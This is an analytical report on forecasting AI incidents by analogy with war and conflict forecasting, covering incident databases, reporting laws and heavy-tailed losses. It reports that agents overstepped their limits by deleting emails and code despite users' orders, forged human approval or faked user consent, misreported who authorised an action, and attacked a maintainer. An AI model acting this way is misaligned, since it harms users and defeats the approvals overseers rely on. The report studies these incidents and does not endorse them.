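Mengesha and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the earlier paper, are more cautious. They call the trend in investment scams that use deepfakes "unclassifiable". Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but few mentioned AI, most fraud victims never complain, and scammers don't report their failed attempts. The same verdict seems right for the deepfake record, which clearly shows that reported incidents increased but not whether each use of a deepfake became more dangerous on average.

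### Would experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone cannot determine the phase, and that experts should decide with the models' help. The car data strongly support the conclusion about models. The conclusion about experts is plausible, since an expert who knew that Cruise had stopped driving would not have mistaken the later news coverage for rising danger. But the study had no expert panel, so it did not test this.

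Instead, the researchers read the incident reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its withdrawal in October 2023. They say this identified two of the most important shifts in the collision data. The match is rough, because the nearest shifts in that data came in December 2021 and August 2023. The researchers had also already analysed the collision data, so their judgement was not blind.

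The paper's reasoning also assumes that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. This may well be true, but it is what an early warning system is supposed to check. The paper acknowledges that the method detected changes in where and how much the cars drove, not in the risk per car.

In a fair test, researchers would give several panels the incident reports without the collision data and ask each panel to assign phases independently. They could then compare the panels' answers with the collision data and with one another. The panels might not agree closely. Mengesha and colleagues asked small groups of people a much simpler question, whether an incident matched a written description of a harm. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement within the groups averaged 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving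 cars and 0.68 for harms involving chatbots.

Conflict forecasters have an advantage over AI incident forecasters because their data count deaths under fixed rules, so they need no panel to decide what happened each month. They also have a stable denominator, since a country has twelve months every year, while self-driving mileage more than tripled in a single year. But conflict data depend heavily on news reports and miss deaths in places reporters cannot reach.

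### What mandatory reports would have to include

Few laws require companies to report AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving high-risk systems, such as deaths, serious damage to property and violations of fundamental rights. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for most other cases. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

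The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), so reports about those systems may remain scarce until then. It also gives the AI Office a larger role, and the office will receive some serious incident reports directly (Orrick, 2026, *EU AI Act Update*).

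California's law requires only developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report a "critical safety incident". They must do so within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The term covers deaths and injuries caused by the theft or alteration of a model or by loss of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Only this last category can provide a warning before anyone is hurt. New York will use the same definition from 2027. Neither state requires developers to make the reports public.

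These laws should produce better evidence about individual incidents, but they will not produce incident rates. The report forms that Sidhu and colleagues compare cover what happened, when, which system was involved, why it failed and whom it harmed, but not how often people used the system without trouble. A company with no incidents would not fill in a form, so its safe use would not be counted.

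California's rules for self-driving cars avoid this problem by requiring every company to report its mileage, whether or not it had a collision. Equivalent rules for other AI systems would require companies to report usage regularly, broken down by model and type of task. They would also require all companies to use the same definition of an incident and to give the date of each incident as well as the date of the report.

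Figures from even one company can help estimate how often harm occurs. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It has also disclosed how often its models respond badly to difficult conversations of this kind. From these figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful responses by all chatbots in the United States rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the relevant conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a harmful response fell from about 60% to a third. The estimate assumes that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which may be badly wrong. But the AI Incident Database, which has two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, could not have supported any estimate of the rate.

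Measuring the use of AI agents will be harder, because a "run" can last a minute or a day. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. As runs get longer, incidents per run could rise even while incidents per hour of work fall, so regulators would need to collect both rates. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could work with model providers to track customers' use, which might provide the usage figures needed to calculate these rates sooner than new laws would.

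Even with good denominators, forecasting would remain a problem. Abraham and colleagues fitted three standard models to the same deepfake data and got forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. Sidhu and colleagues list incident forecasting as an open problem for AI, although it is established practice in aviation, epidemiology and cybersecurity. They ask which methods from those fields could be applied to AI, and how forecasters could find indicators of failures that have never happened. Near misses are an obvious source of such indicators, and other high-risk industries collect them systematically. AI has no widely adopted system for doing so, though the Loss of Control Observatory has begun to collect public reports of one kind of near miss.

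## The Loss of Control Observatory and the forecast that next month will resemble this one

Anyone who builds a model to forecast AI incidents should first check that it predicts them better than assuming no change. Conflict forecasters have applied this test for years, and many of their models have failed it. The Loss of Control Observatory, which collects public reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes, has now released enough figures to try the test on forecasts of AI incidents.

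### The VIEWS contests

The Violence Early Warning System (VIEWS), a research project based in Uppsala and Oslo, has run two forecasting contests. In the first, teams predicted how the number of deaths in each place would change. According to *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, most of their models scored worse than one that always predicted no change. A few beat it, and the organisers concluded that complex models using large amounts of data were the best individual tools for predicting changes.

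In the second contest, 13 teams submitted 24 entries. Using data up to April 2024, they forecast deaths in conflicts involving a government for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. They could make forecasts for every country, or for squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East. They also forecast the years 2018 to 2023 from earlier data, because a single year is too short to rank models reliably. For each place and month, a team could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls, whose spread showed how uncertain the team was.

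The organisers asked for the spread because an average can hide a serious danger. A country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths has an expected toll of 1.2, the same as a country certain to have one or two deaths.

A standard score for such forecasts, which Bodentien and Rüter used to tune their entry, is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *H*(*x*))² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of at most *x* deaths, and *H*(*x*) is 1 if the actual toll was at most *x* and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error.

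For the country with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and otherwise none, a forecaster who states exactly those odds will average a score of 1.188, where lower is better, and one who always forecasts zero deaths will average 1.2. Knowing the exact odds therefore improves the score by only 1%. A forecaster who gives the true average of 1.2 deaths as a single number does about twice as badly as the one who says zero. This problem is common because 87% of country-months and 99% of the months in the smaller squares have no deaths.

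Some teams in the second contest used only past death tolls. Drauz and Becker used the spread of each country's recent monthly tolls as the forecast. Bodentien and Rüter fitted a statistical distribution to the tolls. The teams acknowledge in their summaries that Drauz and Becker's model cannot predict a change of trend and that Bodentien and Rüter's cannot predict an outbreak.

### Why history is hard to beat

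Chadefaux and Schincariol argue in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) that models of this kind are more than benchmarks, because conflict is driven mainly by its own recent course. In their view, violence leads to more violence, comes in bursts, and changes as the people involved adapt to one another. They found that adding structural conditions to a model often improved its forecasts little or made them worse, and they conclude that past outcomes are the right basis for forecasting when data are sparse.

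There is also a statistical reason to expect this. The VIEWS organisers gave each team about 100 variables, and with so few outbreaks to learn from, a complex model can easily fit coincidences rather than real patterns. A model that uses only past death tolls has fewer coincidences to fit.

Despite this finding, structural conditions can matter for early warning. In a country at war, last month's death toll already reflects poverty and politics, so adding them to a model does little to improve its forecasts. In a peaceful country, the toll is zero whether the underlying danger is high or low, so other information can add the most there, as Mueller and Rauh found with news text.

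A model can score well and still miss every outbreak. Suppose that 87 of 100 countries are at peace, and that in each of the other 13 the monthly death toll typically changes by 50. An outbreak then kills 30 people in one of the peaceful countries. The persistence baseline, which forecasts no deaths in any peaceful country, has a total error of 13 × 50 + 30 = 680, and the missed outbreak accounts for only 4% of it. A second model that predicted the outbreak exactly, but had 5% more error on the existing wars, would have a slightly larger total error of 682.5.

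### How the Observatory counts incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe how it works in *Scheming in the wild*. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour that is either covert or misaligned. Openly ignoring an order to stop therefore counts.

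The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950 such posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then gave each of the remaining 183,420 posts a score out of 9, instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. After removing experiments and merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

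In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed that the user had written the message. The only incident to score an 8, the highest score given, began when a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code that an agent had offered. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Most of the harm across all the incidents was minor or easily reversed, but some users lost data permanently.

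The total depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, a score that allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about the post's credibility. A cutoff of 6 would have reduced the total to 182.

Two people rated 52 posts to check the scoring. Their agreement with each other, adjusted for chance, was 0.70, while Opus 4.6's agreement with their combined rating was 0.77. This comparison slightly favors the model, because combining two people's ratings removes some of their individual error.

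A bigger concern is that 52 posts are far too few to measure the rate of false alarms. Only about one post in 200 scored 5 or more, so if Opus 4.6 wrongly passed one harmless post in 400, about 460 reports would be false, or about half of the 895. The researchers also accept that some screenshots may be fake, although they told the model to give lower scores to jokes, promotions and implausible claims.

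### What the fivefold rise shows

The Observatory recorded 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the period and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same time, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

If people had simply been posting more of the same, the 65 incidents would have grown to about 111. The actual increase was larger, so a general rise in discussion cannot explain all of it. Chance is also an implausible explanation because the daily counts at the beginning and the end were so far apart.

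The comparison does not show that agents became more likely to misbehave. The count can rise just because people use agents more, as car crashes can rise because people drive more, and there is no public count of the tasks people give to agents. If agent use grew about fivefold, each task could have been as safe as before. About threefold growth would be enough if users also became 1.7 times as likely to post about an incident.

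The quality of the evidence may have changed too. The share of screened posts that scored 5 or more rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. More scheming could explain this increase, but so could users learning to post clearer screenshots. Agents that work through a command line also leave a written record of what they did, which is easier to judge than a chatbot's evasive answer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list a greater tendency to scheme, wider use of agents, and more attention to good evidence as possible causes. According to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the Observatory similarly warns that its later counts depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post about problems.

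### A forecast for July 2026

The Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on an update that the Centre published on 28 August. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) gives rounder figures that agree: more than 300 incidents in July, almost twice as many as in June. The exact numbers come from press coverage, so they are less secure than those in the Observatory's paper. (The OECD's automated monitor picked up the story as well. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry about more than 300 incidents, which illustrates how hard it is to compare counts from different databases.)

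At the end of June, the persistence baseline would have predicted 158 incidents for July. A second simple rule is to assume that the growth of the previous winter would resume. The 4.9-fold rise took place between two windows about four months apart, so the monthly growth factor was

4.9^(1/4) ≈ 1.49,

and the forecast for July is 158 × 1.49, or about 235. Spreading the rise over all five months of data collection would give 217, but this understates the growth, because the middles of the two windows are only four months apart.

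Both forecasts were too low, the growth rule by 71 incidents and persistence by 148. If incidents were independent and the underlying rate had not changed, the count would typically vary by only about 13 either way, so July's figure reflects a real change. That change could be in what people posted, since news of that month's breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, may have prompted more users to report problems.

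On this evidence the growth rule looks better, but it would have failed badly in the spring. A forecast for June made on 12 March would have started from the latest count, 319. The table compares the two rules on both occasions, assuming the Observatory's methods did not change in between.

| Month forecast | Starting point | Persistence | Growth rule | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 319, in the 32 days to 12 March | 319 | about 1,300 | 158 |
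| July 2026 | 158, in June | 158 | 235 | 306 |

Persistence was wrong by a factor of about two each time, once too high and once too low. The growth rule was wrong by a factor of 1.3 in July and about 8 in June. The June forecast is a harder test because its horizon is more than three months, so the growth compounds for longer. Still, a government that had planned for 1,300 incidents would have had good reason to distrust the next forecast.

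Sina also reports 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, compared with 9.9 in July and a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Most of those 30 days were in July, so the figure is not a separate test. For the whole of August, persistence predicts 306 incidents and the growth rule about 455. A pace of 11.3 a day would give 350, which is closer to the persistence forecast, although a 30-day average lags when a count is rising quickly.

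Two forecasts are far too few to choose between the rules, but they set a minimum standard for anything more elaborate. Forecasters often express the comparison as skill:

skill = 1 − (model's error ÷ baseline's error).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one no better than the baseline has a skill of 0. Against persistence, the growth rule had a skill of about 0.5 in July and about −6 in June. An AI warning model should have positive skill against both simple rules, over many months, before anyone relies on it. Its developers should also report results separately for months when the count changed direction. Otherwise, good results in uneventful months could hide a failure to predict any of the surges, just as Mueller and Rauh's overall score hid the failure of conflict history to predict conflict in peaceful countries.

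### Why new models may break the pattern

A persistence forecast may work less well for AI than for war. In a war, this month's violence helps to cause next month's because armies stay in the field and people seek revenge. But when an AI agent deletes someone's files, that does little to make another agent do the same. AI incidents persist mainly because the same people keep using the same systems for the same tasks.

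A developer can change how AI agents behave within days by releasing a new model or letting an agent take more steps without asking permission. A few companies make most of the widely used models, so one decision can affect agents everywhere, whereas nobody can start or stop dozens of wars at once. The systems the Observatory monitored changed during its first five months. Some incidents involved Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released after data collection began.

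A release can also reduce incidents. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database in 2025, and Replit updated the agent after the incident attracted wide attention. If a fix works and reaches every user at once, one type of failure could become rare almost immediately.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. Users often take weeks to switch to a new model, which would spread out its effect, and July's surge may have had other causes. The Observatory's daily counts could help test the hypothesis. Researchers would compare the weeks before and after each major release, ideally with a separate count for each model, and check whether incidents changed more than in ordinary weeks.

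If releases do matter, AI forecasters have an advantage over conflict forecasters, because developers know roughly when they will release a model and outsiders don't have that kind of information about a coup. Developers could share their release schedules in confidence with a monitoring body, which could then adjust its forecast before a release has an effect instead of a month afterward. Release dates would be a sensible first variable to add to a persistence model, followed by figures on agent use.

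### Small incidents and catastrophe

Even a model that predicted the Observatory's count to within 10% every month would not be forecasting catastrophe. The Observatory can record only what users notice and choose to post. An agent that successfully hid its actions would not appear in the count, so if agents became better at concealment, the count could fall while the danger grew. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no clear cases of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's stated reasoning differs from its actual reasoning. They suggest such cases may be too subtle to notice outside an experiment.

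The monthly total also gives every incident the same weight. Three hundred cases of agents deleting files would not show that any agent could resist being shut down, or would try to. InternetUA reports that the share of incidents with more serious consequences has grown as well, which is more relevant to the risk of catastrophe than the doubling of the total.

The kinds of incident that occur may be even more informative. The cases Sina describes include an agent that inserted fake user messages into a conversation to simulate consent. Another imitated its user's writing style to make up an instruction to delete a folder of source code. A third was required to get human approval for its actions and forged it. Developers rely on human approval to keep agents in check, so one well-documented forgery reveals a weakness in an important safeguard, even in a month when the total number of incidents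 falls. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe the behaviour they found as a precursor to more serious scheming. That description is reasonable, but the monthly count of such incidents is weak evidence of how near a catastrophe is.

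## The sizes of wars and the sizes of AI losses

Counts of events are a poor guide to harm when a few events cause most of it. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 38 interstate wars from 1946 to 2003 killed an average of about 93,000 soldiers each. Together they killed about 3.5 million, roughly a fifth of the 16.6 million battle deaths in the Second World War. If AI losses follow a similar pattern, a forecaster could predict the number of incidents correctly every year and still badly misjudge the harm.

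### Power laws and averages

Researchers often describe the sizes of wars with a power law:

P(*X* > *x*) = (*x*/*x*_min)^(−*a*).

The left side is the chance that an event is larger than *x*, and *x*_min is the size above which the pattern holds. The exponent *a* determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Events ten times as large are 100 times rarer if *a* is 2, but only about three times rarer if *a* is 0.5.

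When *a* is above 1, the average size is *x*_min × *a*/(*a* − 1), which is twice *x*_min if *a* is 2 and 11 times *x*_min if *a* is 1.1. When *a* is 1 or below, the average is infinite. The average of any actual record is still finite, but it tends to keep growing as more events are added. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the number of events typically makes the largest one four times as large and doubles the average.

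Suppose that a record contains 100 events. The next event has a 1 in 101 chance of being the largest so far, since any of the 101 is equally likely to be. If it does set a record, the chance that it is more than ten times the old one is 10^(−*a*). The overall chance is therefore

10^(−*a*) ÷ 101,

or about 0.3% if *a* is 0.5 and 0.01% if *a* is 2. Over the next 100 events, the chance of at least one that large is about 24% in the first case and 1% in the second. If sizes followed an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail, the chance for the next event would be about one in 47 trillion.

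### What a few quiet decades can prove

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) covers 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with an *a* of about 0.53. (The paper reports 1.53 because it uses a form of the law whose exponent is larger by one.) *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years and includes civilian deaths. Its estimates correspond to an *a* of about 0.63 to 0.67.

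Taken literally, all these values imply an infinite average, which is impossible because a war can't kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as an upper limit and calculated the average that the fitted tail implies below it. For conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people in today's population, this average is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the historical average. The historical average is too low because the record probably doesn't yet include the largest wars that the same process could produce.

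The long peace since the Second World War is weak evidence that large wars have become less likely. Clauset counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 soldiers. Such wars began about every 6 years before 1940 and about every 13 years from then until 2003. He simulated many histories in which the risk never changed, and 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the long peace.

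This test favors the view that nothing changed, because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years, whereas believers in the long peace point to one particular date. A constant rate would produce five or fewer large wars in a fixed 64-year period about 15% of the time, which is still too often to rule out luck. Clauset estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically convincing, or only a few decades less if there were no large wars.

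Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from the gaps between wars. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If such wars start at random, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52%, so a gap that long is weak evidence that the risk has changed. Cirillo and Taleb stress that the data do not show that the risk has stayed the same either. The few years without an AI catastrophe are even weaker evidence about the risk of one.

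### Why size is hard to predict

A war could become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating. To find out which matters most, Clauset and colleagues compared deaths in each year of a war with deaths in the next, using wars from 1946 to 2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise by a given factor as to fall by it. With each further year of fighting, there was about a 10% chance that deaths would roughly double and about a 1% chance that they would rise tenfold or more.

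These changes multiply, so a few bad years in a row can turn a small war into an enormous one. A simulation based only on the length of civil wars and their first-year deaths produced too few wars of intermediate size. When the researchers added escalation, the simulated sizes closely matched the real ones. The evidence for interstate wars is weaker because there were too few to model directly, so the researchers adjusted the civil war model until it fitted.

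They also found that civil wars tended to de-escalate once they killed more than about 500 people a year, while large interstate wars did not. They suggest that the sides in a civil war may run short of fighters and money within one country, whereas states at war can conscript, raise taxes and draw in allies.

Clauset and colleagues then simulated civil wars in four countries. The most common result was around 50,000 battle deaths in China and India, and around 10,000 in the United States and Nigeria. But most of the simulated tolls were spread between 1,000 and 1,000,000. Some of that range is there because population is the only fact about each country that the model uses. Even so, someone who knew that a civil war was about to start would have little idea how many people it would kill.

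*Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (Kushwaha, Oh and colleagues, 2025) groups conflict events in Africa into 5,659 chains of related violence and describes each chain with 22 background indicators, including population, roads, income and rainfall. An algorithm sorts the chains into three types, labelled major unrest, local conflict, and sporadic and spillover events. The types look sensible. The Boko Haram and Al-Shabaab insurgencies, for example, both count as major unrest.

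Yet knowing a conflict's type was almost no help in predicting its size. It removed less than 0.1 of the about 1.3 bits of uncertainty about size, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. When the researchers gradually changed the categories into ones that sorted conflicts perfectly by deaths, the categories lost nearly all their information about population before they gained any about deaths. Training a separate model for each type usually made predictions of size worse, perhaps partly because each model had less data to learn from.

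AI incident databases classify incidents by sector, cause and type of harm. These categories can help a regulator decide who should respond, but the African data give a reason to doubt that they will predict severity. Information about how an incident could spread, such as how many other systems use the component that failed, seems more likely to predict it.

### No one has measured the tail of AI losses

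No one appears to have published a severity distribution fitted to the losses from AI incidents, in either money or lives. The main obstacle is that most incident records omit the size of the loss.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tracker rates each type of harm from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. The ratings rank incidents by severity but don't measure how much worse one is than another. A 5 could be ten or a thousand times as bad as a 4, and a loss far larger than any so far would also be rated 5.

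The paper's measure of concentration can also mislead a reader looking for heavy tails. Environmental harm scores highest, apparently because almost every incident has the lowest environmental rating. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean greater severity.

The self-driving car data are no better for this purpose. Abraham and colleagues found that 96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor in severity, and only three were rated substantial.

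Two other studies have fitted curves to related data. *RiskNet* (2026) reports an approximate power law, with *a* at about 1.5, for the number of news reports per AI incident, which measures attention rather than harm. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) covers the severity of errors made by 21 language models. For 17 of them, severe errors were more common than an exponential curve would predict, but a pure power law was not the best fit for any. The severity scale had only eight levels above zero, and an error in an answer does not necessarily cause a loss.

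### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record for a crypto theft was $1.4 billion (AiSeek, *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack*, 2026, a summary of news reports). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, says the crypto industry suffers three or four hacks a day (Ingham, *Crypto industry hit by three or four hacks a day*, 2026). At that rate, the Binance theft added less than 0.1% to the year's count of hacks.

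The new record was 4.5 times the old one. If *a* were 0.5, nearly half of all new records would be at least 4.5 times the previous one, compared with about 5% if *a* were 2. The jump therefore fits a heavier tail better, though one record is weak evidence.

The size of this loss depends on what one counts. Binance reported that $2.85 billion of the assets had been frozen or intercepted, which would leave about $3.5 billion missing. It had also replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Customers may therefore lose little even if the company loses an enormous amount.

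It is harder to tell whether this was an AI loss. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that, by Binance's own account, an AI tool was involved in the theft. EconoTimes adds that the attackers used a tampered software download, and that these methods together helped them reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the hijacked tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. In the headline of *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames employees who let AI write their code. Both explanations concern Binance's own use of AI.

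Others suspected the attackers of using AI. Lee Kwang-wook, a South Korean lawyer, wrote in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026) that this was unconfirmed but likely, because they had broken into such a leading exchange. That inference is weak, because the group had prepared for months. Zhao said that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". He was talking about hacking in general, but 24/7 Wall St. turned his remark into a claim about this theft in the headline of *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). On 30 October, before Binance had published its findings, an expert quoted in Sinkewicz's *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (2026) was already treating the theft as a sign of coming AI attacks.

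How a database handles this dispute could affect its total and average loss more than all its other entries. For example, a database might contain 100 AI incidents that cost $10 million each, or $1 billion in total. If the editors add the whole Binance theft, it makes up 86% of the new total, and the average loss rises to $72 million. If they attribute a tenth of the theft to AI, the average is about $16 million.

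An investigation is unlikely to establish precisely what share of the loss to attribute to the AI tool. The tool was necessary for the entire loss if the thieves could not have succeeded without it, but it may have added nothing if they would have found another way in. The most sensible course is to publish totals with and without such cases and to explain what the AI did in each.

### Should we expect a heavy tail?

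Without a fitted distribution for AI losses, the best numerical evidence comes from neighbouring fields. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) finds a power law plausible for the number of victims in cyber incidents, weighted by the paper's own method. With *a* at 0.74, incidents ten times larger are about 5.5 times rarer. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) finds an approximate power law in the number of power outages caused by large events. In both fields, many people depend on the same software or equipment and can lose it at the same time.

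One flaw in an AI model could affect an unusually large share of users at once because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, found that the model was reinforcing some users' delusions, and reversed the change within a week. Three firms also provide about 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on.

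Damage could also spread quickly between systems that use different models. Researchers have demonstrated malicious instructions that pass from one agent to another, although Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss from such an attack as of July 2026. Lee cites a case published by Google in which an intruder used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. If each round of spread multiplies the damage, as escalation does in war, losses could have a heavy tail and grow over hours instead of years.

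The main reason to expect a bound on AI losses is that people decide what an AI system is allowed to do. Lee argues that an assistant that summarises documents doesn't need to see every customer's records or send data to outside addresses. He recommends separating permission to read data from permission to change it, and permission to draft messages from permission to send them, so that a deceived AI can do only limited damage.

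Such limits are less protective when many systems fail together, because

maximum loss = limit per agent × number of agents that fail together.

An agent that can spend at most $1,000 can lose at most $1,000. If a million copies have the same flaw and an attacker exploits all of them, the limit is $1 billion. Tighter permissions reduce the loss per copy. The number of copies exploited depends on how varied the models are and how quickly developers fix the flaw. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with a different provider, which should help when a model goes offline but not when it does harm without anyone noticing.

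Insurers currently protect themselves with exclusions and with policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars, which cap what they pay but not how much harm occurs.

A heavy tail seems the safer assumption for failures that can spread through shared models or infrastructure. An incident confined to one company's systems is more like a civil war, where the damage is limited by how much there is to destroy. The Binance theft shows that this limit can still be very high.

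### Small incidents are a poor guide to large ones

Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, but they see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more costly. In 2022 a chatbot for Air Canada invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, saying that false statements in its AI search results had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed".

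This may be right, but a rising maximum is weak evidence for it. Their index of incidents doubled each year, so there were about four times as many in 2025 as in 2023. With an unchanged distribution, four times as many events will typically make the largest one twice as large if *a* is 2, and 16 times as large if *a* is 0.5.

The exponent is very hard to estimate from a few large losses. Its standard error is roughly *a* divided by the square root of the number of events in the tail. If ten large AI losses gave an estimate of 1, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. About one large loss in 16 would be more than 1,000 times the minimum size if the exponent were 0.4, compared with about one in 63,000 if it were 1.6.

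Adding hundreds of small incidents would not necessarily help, because they may follow a different pattern from large ones. Clauset's power law fits only wars with more than about 7,000 deaths. Small and large AI incidents may differ in cause even more than small and large wars do. An invented refund policy, for example, is little evidence of how far a malicious instruction could spread between agents. Small incidents are more informative when they expose a weakness that a large one could share, as the forged approvals in the Observatory's records did.

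### Stress tests and scenario limits

When the tail is heavy, the upper limit on losses can matter more than the number of incidents. Suppose losses start at $1 million, *a* is 0.5, and something stops any loss from exceeding a fixed cap. With a cap of $10 billion, the average loss is about $200 million. With a cap of $1 trillion, it is about $2 billion. If *a* is 2, the average is about $2 million with either cap. In the heavy-tailed case, a company or government could learn more from finding out what would stop a loss from growing than from counting another year of small losses.

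In a stress test, testers assume that something has gone wrong and estimate how much damage could follow. Binance said that the attackers used an engineer's compromised laptop and a weakness in the system for approving transactions. Before the theft, a tester could have assumed that an attacker controlled one such laptop and calculated how much money could be withdrawn before a second person or system had to approve. This would not have required forecasting who would attack or when. A hard limit on withdrawals might then have reduced the loss from billions to millions.

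For failures that affect many companies, Trout and colleagues want insurers and public authorities to develop detailed catastrophe scenarios. Each would define the event, trace how losses would spread, and estimate the probable maximum loss and the loss expected once in 100 or 250 years. They also want someone to track how many agents depend on the same models, cloud services and tools, which nobody does systematically.

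Trout and colleagues offer nuclear power as a precedent. With very little accident data, insurers estimated that serious incidents would happen about once in 400 reactor-years. A later study found this roughly right, while the estimate in a government report of the time was once in 20,000. Trout and colleagues give some of the credit to the insurers' engineers and their plant inspections. The example is encouraging, but it concerns how often accidents happened, not how bad the worst could be. Reactors also changed much more slowly than AI does.

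The figures for a loss once in 250 years would deserve little trust for AI, since they depend on the tail of the distribution, which nobody has measured. The maximum losses are more useful, provided that testers try to break the limits they assume. For example, if a scenario assumes that a provider can shut down a faulty model within an hour, the provider can rehearse the shutdown and time it. A successful rehearsal does not prove that the limit would hold against an AI system that was trying to get around it. For loss of control in the strict sense, the number of people alive, which is Cirillo and Taleb's limit, may be the only certain one.

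## The agent breaches of summer 2026 as conditions and triggers

On 17 December 2010, Mohamed Bouazizi, a street vendor in the Tunisian town of Sidi Bouzid, set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. Protests spread across the country, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011 after 23 years in power. The conditions for unrest were well known. Many young graduates had no work, people resented the corruption of the president's family, and the mining region around Gafsa had protested for months in 2008. But nobody could have known which act would start an uprising. Another street vendor, Abdesslem Trimech, had set himself on fire in Monastir in March 2010, and no national revolt followed.

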